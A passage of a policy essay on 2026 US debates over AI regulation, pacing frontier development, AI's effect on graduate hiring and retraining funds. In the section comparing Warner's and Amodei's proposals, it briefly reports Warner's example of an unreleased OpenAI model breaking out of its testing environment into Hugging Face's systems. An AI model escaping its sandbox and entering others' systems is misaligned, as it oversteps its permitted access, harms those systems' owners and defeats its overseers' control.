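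The votes support Warner's prediction that the public would direct its anger at data centres first, but they don't clearly support his idea that data centres are a proxy for AI in general. Opponents complained about electricity bills and water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and people would have the same complaints about an aluminium smelter. The places that voted were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised.

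This makes the results awkward for Sanders as well as for the industry. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the water supply has not endorsed a national halt until Congress passes AI safeguards, and might well accept Warner's conditions instead. Warner had called the moratorium idiocy and still won re-election that day in the state with the most data centres, though voters choose a senator for many reasons.

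The White House framework would still allow such local votes, because it leaves zoning to the states. If Congress adopted it as written, a town could refuse a data centre, but its state legislature could not require safety tests for the models trained in one. People worried about AI itself would then have few ways to act on that worry except opposing data centres, so Warner's theory that such opposition is a proxy for concern about AI would be more accurate than it is now.

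### Pacing from within the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, people could have too little time to check one model before its successor arrives.

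Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slowdown across the leading companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported him, Axios reported in December. Direct competitors rarely agree in public that they should all slow down. Trump rejected the calls for more oversight that followed the essay, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026).

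At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, it matters how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it is "willing (or required)" to hold the model back when something looks wrong.

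His plan has five parts. Developers of frontier models would have to assess the models' risks, let outsiders test them, and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too dangerous. A company that developed a much stronger model than its previous one would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

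The most original part is the wait, which Parekh (2026) calls a "speed limit" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months and waited 90 days each time, then for about half the year it could not use its best model for research. Its researchers could still use the previous one, so work would slow but not stop.

Parekh reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the rule, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The short wait fits his argument that a company waiting alone loses ground to those that do not, so it can wait only briefly, and only a law could impose a long wait on everybody. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. He signed the White House accord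 in September but was asking Congress for mandatory rules two months later, so he evidently does not think the accord is enough.

Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a report in the conservative *National Review*. Terry emphasises that Amodei wants the government to impose Anthropic's own rules on all its competitors, a point close to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

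In a confidential draft bill that leaked in October, Anthropic proposed that the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a high threshold is hard to reconcile with the view that the company wants strict rules in order to crush small competitors. But it also supports a different suspicion, that Anthropic wants a law it will rarely have to obey.

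Warner agrees with more of this view than of the other two. He also wants mandatory testing by outsiders, which he compares to crash-testing cars. In September he cited the companies' own warnings to support his case. But he does not trust the industry to restrain itself, and told the Virginia reporters that "we cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs". Amodei is unlikely to object, since he is also asking for a law.

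Warner and Amodei differ on when the checks should happen. Under the bill Warner co-sponsored in September, developers would give the government a frontier model at least 45 days before its public release. Amodei's wait would start earlier, before the model does any work on its successor inside the company. In Warner's favourite example, which he described in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A deadline based on the public release date could easily have come too late to prevent that. Warner's bill also provides for standards to secure test environments, which would help if they were enforced in time.

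Amodei's plan, on the other hand, does little about Warner's main fear. A model that endangers no one's life could pass every test and still put thousands of analysts out of work. Slower progress would give those analysts more time to find other work, but only as a side effect.

### Where the four views part

Warner, the White House, Sanders and Amodei disagree partly because they expect AI to have different effects on jobs. Warner and Amodei have both forecast heavy losses of entry-level office jobs, while the White House saw a trend to study. If the White House is right, Warner's urgency about jobs is misplaced. Many economists also doubt that AI has put many people out of work yet. Sanders's position depends least on the forecast, because he would object to a few billionaires controlling AI even in a booming labour market.

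They also disagree about who should pay. The White House wants data-centre operators to cover the cost of their power, but would leave retraining mostly to existing programmes. Warner wants the AI industry to help pay for displaced workers. Sanders proposes a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund. None of the five parts of Amodei's November plan concerns displaced workers.

Warner is closer to the White House than he sounds in doubting that government can act well at speed. He told AI companies through Kantrowitz that if government designed the transition alone, "we'll probably screw it up". The White House concludes that government should do less, while Warner asks the companies to help it do better. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say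 hello. Amodei would hold AI back at the most dangerous points to give those institutions time to act. Sanders would stop building data centres until they had acted.

The three views differ most over China. Trump argues that slowing down would hand China an advantage. Warner says the same about a moratorium but denies it about his own guardrails, so he needs to explain why one delay would lose the race and the other would not. The obvious explanation is that 45 days of testing is a much smaller handicap than a halt with no end date. He has also argued that a country can lose the lead in other ways. He fears a populist backlash, and he thinks foreign customers may turn to Chinese models if an American company can be ruined whenever it falls out with the administration.

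Amodei's answer works only if the nearest Chinese competitor is more than 90 days behind, since a 90-day wait would otherwise give up the lead. He has long wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would lengthen the lead and make waiting less risky. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes those chips, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, according to Parekh.

An agreement with China would make the choice easier, because neither country would have to slow down alone. The employees who signed the July letter wanted an international effort, and Warner told Kantrowitz that if there was ever an issue for the whole world to think through together, it was this one. Such an agreement is more plausible than talk of a race suggests. Both governments worry about AI safety, and in September Trump and Xi Jinping were preparing to discuss it in person, according to PBS News'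 *As China and U.S. compete for AI dominance, both have shared concerns* (2026).

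## Whether AI is behind graduates' trouble finding work

Young graduates find it harder to get work than before the pandemic. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026 (New York Fed, 2026). Many of them blame AI, and in a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said it had already affected hiring in their field (Gaines, 2026). Gaines also interviewed Irene Chang, a new engineering graduate from Georgia Tech, who had applied for about 450 jobs and had 19 interviews but no offers. Chang suspects that AI is part of the reason, but applicants can rarely find out why an employer rejected them.

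Economists cannot see the reason either, so they usually compare jobs with different levels of AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist with. Researchers list each occupation's tasks and judge which ones AI is likely to be good at, as the think tank Economic Innovation Group (2025) explains. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks score high, while construction workers score low.

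A high score does not mean that AI is taking the job. AI may help the worker do more, or the employer may not use it at all. Exposed jobs are also mostly office jobs, and they employ more graduates, pay better and are easier to do from home than other jobs. If exposed jobs decline, any of those differences, rather than AI, could be the reason, and economists disagree mostly about which one.

Researchers agree much more about the labour market as a whole. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had raised the US unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, according to CBS News (2026). SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy, found that unemployment had risen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between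 AI and total employment. But young workers are a small part of that total, so large changes in their employment could go unnoticed in the overall figures.

### The payroll study

The best evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It follows the same firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

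They found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

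Many news reports, including Gaines's, give the shortfall as 16%, a figure from an earlier version of the study. In that version, the economists used a statistical model to adjust for whatever else was happening at each firm. They now prefer the simpler comparison, which would have given 15% in July 2025. The gap has widened, but part of the difference between 16% and 19% comes from the change of method.

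The gap opened because firms in the study hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed those in exposed jobs any faster than before. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Warner's law firm also cut hiring when it decided to take no first-year associates.

Brynjolfsson's explanation is that language models learn from text, so they are best at the kind of knowledge people write down in textbooks and manuals. New graduates have mostly that kind of knowledge. Experienced colleagues also know things that are much harder to learn from documents, such as how to handle a difficult client or which of the firm's procedures to ignore.

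Some of the study's results fit this explanation well. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude for different tasks, distinguishing uses in which Claude does the work from those in which it helps a person do it. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where Claude mainly does the work, and the effect was weaker among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such decline in occupations where Claude mainly helps. A direct test of the textbook theory gave it weaker support. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant once the economists accounted for how many graduates each occupation employs.

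Adjusting for education also weakens the main result. In the sample the economists prefer, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that decline to 9 points. In another sample, the adjusted decline is only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The economists argue that the adjustment may remove part of the effect they are trying to measure, because if AI replaces what colleges teach, it should hurt graduate jobs most.

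That is a fair argument, but the study offers limited support for Warner's worry about graduates, because the link with AI is weakest in the jobs they typically do. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment declined overall, and the occupation's exposure to AI made little difference. Exposure made a much clearer difference in occupations with few graduates.

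The payroll sample also isn't representative of the country, because it has too many large firms and too many jobs exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2 points behind in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a gap small enough to be chance. Changes in how the bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, at 23 and 21 points. So the finding looks solid for banks, consultancies and software firms but doubtful for the whole economy.

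The figure of 19% also depends on what would have happened without AI. About 57% of the young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so the results for 100 of them look like this:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | −11% |
| In the three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 | +10% |
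| Total | 100 | 98 | −2% |

Some of the four extra people in less exposed jobs may be there because they could not get exposed ones. If so, the comparison counts them twice, as a loss in one group and as growth in the other. If that were true of all four, the real shortfall would be closer to 11% than to 19%. But employment grew in every older age group, so young people's employment would probably have grown too if nothing had held it back.

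The first version of the study, released in August 2025, changed some minds, including that of the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that he had considered the debate "well and truly settled" against an AI effect. The economists, however, describe their results as early indicators, not proof of cause. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the new version, concedes that their estimates within firms have become more sensitive to technical choices.

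Government records give them some independent support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used records that match workers to employers to compare combinations of industry and state, such as finance in New York, by their exposure to AI. After statistical adjustment, employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

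These records come from employers' filings, so the result does not depend on which companies are ADP customers. But they don't include occupations, so a bank's receptionist counts as just as exposed to AI as its analysts. Tucker also found that hiring fell immediately, which is suspicious because few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. Either they cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, or something else was already reducing it.

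### Interest rates and remote work

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, thinks something other than AI is to blame. He told Gaines that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that unemployment among recent graduates began to diverge from everyone else's at about the same time, around April 2022, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*.

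The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates the month before. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and when companies stop expanding, it hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. Slok adds trade disputes and lower immigration as causes. *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's Economic Innovation Group critique of the payroll study's first version, also presented interest rates as a rival explanation.

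The timing is good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what has kept it going. In the payroll data, the jobs most exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that lead by November 2022. If they were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but they lost about 17 more points over the next three and a half years. Interest rates peaked and began to fall well before the end of that period.

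Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate hardly changed. But they based this adjustment on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make or build things, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

Deming suspects remote work, as do Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026). Their analysis for the New York Fed, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, compares graduates in jobs easily done from home, such as software engineering, with graduates in jobs that are not, such as mechanical engineering. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment in the remote-friendly jobs rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates but fell slightly among older workers. In on-site jobs, young graduates' relative position worsened in 2020 but soon recovered. The economists calculate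 that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates.

Their explanation is also plausible, because a manager who knows that a beginner will learn slowly at home has good reason to hire someone with experience instead. At a large company they studied, people who sat near their colleagues got more feedback on their work, and younger staff benefited most. The company hired fewer beginners when its offices closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places.

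This evidence is more detailed than any single-firm evidence for the AI explanation, but it comes from only one firm. The economists call the 64% figure a "back-of-the-envelope calculation", and it covers a period that ended in 2024. A cause that accounted for most of the problem then may account for much less of it in 2026, and the economists accept that AI may matter more in future.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because most jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI. Emanuel and colleagues still found the pattern by remote work when they held AI exposure constant, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the pattern by AI exposure when they held remote work constant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work can't easily explain. Peter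 Lambert and Yannick Schindler compared the two explanations using online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Both probably matter, in proportions that depend on the data and the years studied.

Emanuel and colleagues set out to explain a small rise in unemployment among graduates under 29, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25. Even if AI caused all of it, its effect was 0.6 percentage points, whereas Warner expects a rise of more than 20 points.

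The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely than graduates to work in jobs exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not what is weakening the labour market. A general shortage of openings would hurt young people with and without degrees, but it would not explain the payroll study's main finding that young people in exposed jobs have fared worse than those in other jobs.

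### Companies that spend the most on AI

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposes a more direct test. If AI were replacing junior staff, the companies that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, compared AI spending with staff numbers at more than 21,000 US firms between early 2021 and early 2026. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. "They are hiring more than anyone else," Humlum told Gaines.

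This does count against the simplest story, in which a company buys AI and promptly stops hiring graduates. But a firm may buy more AI because it is growing. A start-up that has just raised $20 million will probably hire people and buy software in the same few months, and a firm losing customers will put off both. AI spending and hiring would then rise together even if AI had no effect on hiring or reduced it somewhat. Suppliers also charge for many AI subscriptions by the user, so hiring can itself increase a company's AI bill.

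To measure AI's effect on junior hiring, researchers need to compare firms that were growing equally fast before some of them adopted AI. Even that comparison could be misleading. An accountancy firm that uses AI well might take clients from its rivals and hire more juniors to serve them, while the rivals hire fewer. Junior jobs could then increase at the firms that use AI most while falling across the industry as a whole.

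The payroll study has cruder evidence that points the other way. ADP conceals its clients' identities, so the economists could not tell which clients used AI. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. They found that young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and had fallen least in the states that use it least. States with heavy use of Claude probably differ in other ways, including how many technology companies they have, so this comparison is no better than the Ramp study at isolating the effect of AI.

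The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a British study that found slower hiring, particularly of junior staff, at firms with high AI exposure. Exposure measures what a firm's staff could use AI for, whereas Ramp and Revelio measured what firms spent on AI. The two results conflict only if the exposed firms are also the firms buying AI.

The report also describes studies of freelance work, where customers can switch to AI immediately without dismissing anyone. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelancers to program machine-learning systems rose by 24%. So AI can replace some paid work quickly and create demand for other work, but companies don't treat employees like freelancers, and few new graduates can program machine-learning systems.

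### Unemployment in the summer of 2026

Warner's forecast was about unemployment among recent graduates, which none of these studies measures. Fairlie and Wu measured it for graduates aged 22 to 25, using data up to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey from which the government calculates the unemployment rate.

They had good reasons to focus on that summer. Firms tend to stop hiring before they lay people off, so any damage should appear early among new graduates. Companies were also using AI much more than in previous years. The investor Marc Andreessen had dismissed claims that AI caused earlier job cuts, arguing that it was not good enough to do the work until December 2025. If he was right, studies of 2023 and 2024 covered too early a period, and the class of 2026 was the first that AI could have seriously harmed.

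The unemployment rate for this group was 7.3% in summer 2026. It had been 6.3% in summer 2022 and 7.8% in summer 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The graduates of 2026 therefore fared worse than those of 2022, when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, but better than those of 2024, who were looking for work when AI was much less capable. The pattern was similar when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking.

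Comparing one summer with another could miss an effect of AI if the rest of the economy had improved at the same time, so Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with two other groups. Graduates aged 30 to 49 have degrees and face the same economy, but have more experience. Young people without degrees are just as inexperienced, but tend to do work that is less exposed to AI. If AI was hurting recent graduates in particular, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to either.

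Finally, they tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to the AI exposure of graduates' occupations, or to how easily people can do those occupations from home. They found some evidence of a link with remote work, which fits the New York Fed's analysis and comes from data two years more recent.

The finding of "no significant rise" doesn't rule out a rise, because the survey covers the whole population and only a small part of its sample consists of recent graduates. If it reaches 2,000 different graduates each summer, which is plausible for a survey of its size, the margin of error is about 1.1 points either way on a rate of 7.3%, and about 1.6 points on the difference between two summers. The whole increase from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.3% in 2026 could therefore be chance, but AI could also have added a percentage point to graduate unemployment without the survey being able to show it.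 The comparison becomes more precise when it uses all four earlier summers, and less precise when it subtracts the change in another group.

A rise of five points would have been obvious, though. The study rules out a large effect of AI on graduate unemployment by August 2026, but not a small one.

The comparison groups also have weaknesses. AI may be costing young people without degrees their jobs too, in fields such as customer service, and the payroll study found signs of that. If so, young people with and without degrees would both be worse off, but the difference between them would stay the same. Comparing with earlier summers doesn't exclude AI's effects either, because ChatGPT was available in three of the four. Fairlie and Wu chose not to assume a starting date for those effects, since nobody agrees on one and the pandemic had distorted the years before. Older graduates are the better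 comparison, because almost every study finds that AI has done little harm to experienced workers.

Fairlie and Wu leave out people who are still studying, so their study misses a graduate who cannot find a job and enrols in law school. The test by occupation also has no occupation to record for someone who has never worked, and it counts someone who has only waited tables as a waiter. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating exposure from what people studied, based on which jobs graduates in each subject used to take soon after college and how exposed those jobs are. A computer science graduate then counts as exposed whether or not she ever finds a job in computing.

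### Fewer office jobs without more unemployment

The payroll study and Fairlie and Wu's are consistent. The number of young people in exposed jobs can fall sharply without much effect on unemployment if they find other work. In the payroll data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2%, so most of them evidently found other work, or others their age found work in their place.

AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some kinds of office work, though nobody has established by how much. It does not yet appear to have caused a noticeable rise in graduate unemployment. Fewer junior openings would still be bad for many graduates, who would miss out on the training an employer would once have given them and might end up in jobs that don't need a degree.

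The payroll study's figures can be converted into an unemployment rate by assuming that nobody found other work. Of every 100 recent graduates working or looking for work, about 94 have jobs, based on the 5.7% unemployment rate the New York Fed reported for June 2026. If, for illustration, 40% of those jobs, or about 38, are highly exposed to AI, a 16% fall in exposed jobs would put six more people out of work and raise the unemployment rate to about 12%. With the newer figure of 19%, the rate would be about 13%.

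Even this calculation is too pessimistic about the present. The fall in exposed jobs has already happened, over three and a half years, so the 5.7% rate includes its effects. The calculation describes a second fall of the same size, this time with nobody finding other work. For the rate to rise from 5.7% to 30%, about 24 of the 38 exposed jobs, nearly two-thirds, would have to go.

Warner could answer that he was predicting a sudden improvement in AI and a sudden reaction from employers, not extrapolating from the past three years. Studies of 2023 to 2026 cannot rule that out. Several economists who disagree about AI's current effect on jobs are closer to him about the future. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum joined other economists, technology executives and researchers in signing an open letter, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution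 did and might displace workers on a large scale. (This is not the letter on pacing AI development that employees of AI companies signed the same month.)

Deming's signature is the most telling, because he does not think AI explains the current weakness in junior hiring. He told Gaines that he expects AI to affect employment later, that it will be "very bumpy and messy", and that it will be a force for good on balance. Humlum thinks it is premature for students to feel cheated by the technology. The letter lends weight to Warner's general concern, but it only warns about what could happen and doesn't endorse a rate of 30% or his date of 2028.

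### Counting jobs that never existed

Economists still disagree partly because the United States does not collect the data they need. The household survey covers everyone and asks about age, education and occupation, but it includes too few people in narrow groups such as software developers aged 22 to 25. Government surveys of employers are larger but do not break down staff by both age and occupation. Tucker's records cover most employers but leave out occupations. ADP's records have nearly all the needed data, but only for ADP's clients, and about 30% of the records lack a job title. Economists had to fill in those titles where possible from the same worker's other records.

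Layoff counts are the most familiar alternative. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that companies announce and the reasons they give. CBS News reported that, by the firm's count, companies had linked nearly 50,000 cuts to AI in the first part of 2026, about 17% of all announced cuts. These counts rely on what companies choose to say, so they can be too high if companies blame AI for cuts it didn't cause ("AI-washing") or too low if companies don't mention AI's role.

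A worse problem is that layoff counts miss the jobs that companies never fill. If the payroll study is right, AI affects young workers mainly by reducing hiring. Every employer could stop hiring graduates, as Warner's law firm did, without changing the number of layoffs.

Warner's answer is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced in November 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, had hired, and were retraining because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to fill because of it. The department would publish the results and could extend the requirement to some private companies.

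The bill's best feature is its question about unfilled posts, because layoff counts don't include them. The question would identify a post left unfilled when an analyst leaves and the company gives her work to Claude. It would work less well for ten new posts that a company would otherwise have created, since no list of those posts exists. Most law firms are private partnerships, so the bill would not cover Warner's own example unless the department chose to include them.

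Companies may also lack the information they would have to report under the bill. A manager may have left a post empty because of AI, a weak sales forecast and a colleague's offer to take on the work. The company would have to decide whether that counted as "because of AI", knowing that investors, employees and senators would read the answer. The reports would help identify large changes and compare one year with another, but they would not settle whether AI was the cause.

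Collecting plain facts and leaving researchers to work out the causes would help more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent data on every worker in the country, including their ages and occupations. Much of this data already exists. Employers report each worker's wages to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states do not ask what job the worker does. If states also collected job titles, and the government linked the records to people's ages, economists could see, within a few months, almost every young person companies hired in every occupation, without employers having to explain their decisions.

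Researchers could better identify the cause if they knew what graduates studied and when they finished, because they could then follow those who never find a first job. They also need to know when each company began using AI and for which tasks. They could then compare companies that were growing at the same rate to see whether junior hiring fell at those that adopted AI first, and whether it fell most in the work they had automated.

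Companies that have ordered staff back to the office offer a good test of the rival explanation, remote work. If remote work is the main obstacle, these companies should start hiring beginners again, as the company in the New York Fed's analysis did. If they still do not hire junior analysts but keep hiring beginners for work that AI cannot do, AI would be the likelier explanation.

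## Who should pay for displaced workers, and whether retraining works

Warner wants AI companies to help design the response to displacement, and the largest to help pay for it, even though economists have not agreed on how many jobs AI has eliminated. He told the Hill and Valley Forum that anyone who expected officials alone to solve the problem was "missing the boat", Munis reported.

Warner's best evidence is his own mistake about coding. He told the Big Technology Podcast that about three years earlier he had thought everyone should learn basic coding, but coding jobs turned out to be among the first that AI threatened. AI companies might have foreseen that sooner than he did. But they also sell AI, so a retraining programme they designed would probably include a lot of training in their own products.

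Warner expects the cost to be huge, and thinks paying it would also protect the companies from a public backlash. He praised a Virginia county for putting its data-centre revenue into affordable housing, a benefit residents could see.

### Paying business students to become nurses

Warner has suggested paying business students to become nurses. On the podcast he credited the idea to somebody else and was not sure it was right. At the forum he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for it. In April he told Semafor's conference that "we" ought to pay first-year students to switch, though he said this partly to provoke a response. He gave no amount on any of these occasions.

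About 1.63 million students were taking business degrees in 2025, according to Munis. Paying a tenth of them $10,000 each would cost $1.63 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. Reaching students early also makes sense, because they lose little by changing degrees in their first year, before they have spent four years on one.

But workers can switch to nursing only if nursing schools have room, and that depends on having enough teachers and hospital placements. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reports that after the 2008 financial crisis, workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition faced long waiting lists for training. Nursing could also follow coding and become a field that workers are urged to train for but that later has fewer jobs.

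### The transition fund

Warner made a more serious proposal on 21 July 2026, when he introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*. It would fund retraining by ending bonus depreciation, a tax break, for AI data centres.

A company that buys equipment can normally deduct the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct the cost at once, which cuts its tax bill in the first year. Warner's bill would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres for five years. Each year the Treasury would calculate the extra tax this raised and transfer it to the fund.

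The bill gives no total, but a rough calculation shows how the money would flow. Suppose companies install $100 billion of new servers every year, pay federal tax at 21%, and must spread their deductions over the usual schedule for computers instead of taking them all at once.

| Year | Extra tax for the fund |
|---|---|
| 1 | $16.8 billion |
| 2 | $10.1 billion |
| 3 | $6.0 billion |
| 4 | $3.6 billion |
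| 5 | $1.2 billion |

The extra tax shrinks because, from the second year, companies also claim the deductions they had to postpone. If they bought more servers each year, the tax would shrink more slowly. Training 500,000 graduates at $15,000 each would cost $7.5 billion, less than half of what the fund would raise in the first year in this example.

However, the companies would only be paying their tax early. In the years after the fund closed, they would get the whole $37.8 billion back through the postponed deductions, and the Treasury would collect that much less. Their real contribution would be similar to an interest-free loan, and future taxpayers, rather than the largest companies, would cover most of the bill.

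Another of Warner's July bills would let data centres keep bonus depreciation if they met efficiency standards, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). If Congress passed both this bill and the fund, it would have to decide whether an efficient data centre should keep the tax break or help pay for retraining.

The fund could pay for several kinds of help:

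- **Training accounts**, which workers would use to pay approved training providers.
- **Tuition aid** for degrees and other credentials in occupations that need workers. The student would pay a third of the cost on enrolling, and another third after dropping out.
- **Grants to employers** that retrain or redeploy staff instead of laying them off. An employer would have to agree targets with the Labor Department, and the government could recover the money if it broke the agreement.
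- **Trials** of other kinds of support, including wage insurance and portable benefits.

Recent graduates are among the priority groups, and nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job to AI. The fund could also pay states to collect job titles along with wage records, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the data on AI and young workers.

The companies would have a small part in the design. A national board would advise the Labor Department, with a third of its appointed members from business, a third from labour groups and a third from government and education. AI developers could be among the business members, but the bill doesn't reserve seats for them. Congress would have to approve the spending separately, so money could build up in the fund while graduates waited for help.

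### A tax credit for training staff

Warner told the Senate in July that the tax system often makes it easier to invest in machines than in people, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026). His remedy is the *Investing in American Workers Act* (2025), which he introduced the previous December. His office announced that Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill in the House.

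The bill would give employers a tax credit worth 20% of what they spend on training above their average for the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. A company that usually spends $1 million and raises this to $1.5 million would get $100,000. A company that spent nothing in at least one of those years would instead get 10% of its total training spending. Small businesses could claim up to $250,000 against payroll taxes, which would help those that make too little profit to owe much income tax.

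Only training that leads to a recognised credential counts, and only for lower-paid employees. Rewarding only the increase in training is sensible, because the government would otherwise pay for a lot of training that companies already do. Even so, it would pay for some extra training that they were about to do anyway. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, most firms that expected to use AI within six months planned to retrain staff, and far fewer planned to change their headcount (*AI and the Labor Market*, 2024).

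The bill does not state its cost or raise money to cover it, so taxpayers would pay, not AI companies. It also would not help the people Warner is most concerned about, graduates who haven't been hired, because they have no employer to claim the credit.

### What Virginia got from its data centres

In March Warner advised the AI industry to watch Virginia, because other states would copy any new deal there. Virginia had exempted data centres from its sales and use tax since 2010, which saved them $1.6 billion in the latest fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The state Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions.

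Democrats led both sides of the argument. E&E News reported in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* that Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats said repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could make Virginia less attractive to business. The dispute held up the state budget for months and threatened Virginia with its first government shutdown.

On 22 June the legislature passed a compromise that kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use (Broadband Breakfast, *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff*, 2026). The tax should raise $600 million a year for two years, according to *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* (Andrews, 2026).

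That is near the bottom of the $500 million to $1 billion range Warner had mentioned, and about a third of the value of the exemption, which E&E News puts at nearly $2 billion a year. The companies will not get this money back later, as they would the extra tax from Warner's fund.

But Warner had wanted the industry to volunteer the money for the economic transition. Bloomberg Government reported in *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) that the state instead imposed a tax, which Spanberger defended as a way to make the industry pay "its fair share" without raising families' costs. Several state senators promised to keep fighting the exemption. A joint commission on tax policy was to review it and make recommendations in late 2026, according to Cville Right Now.

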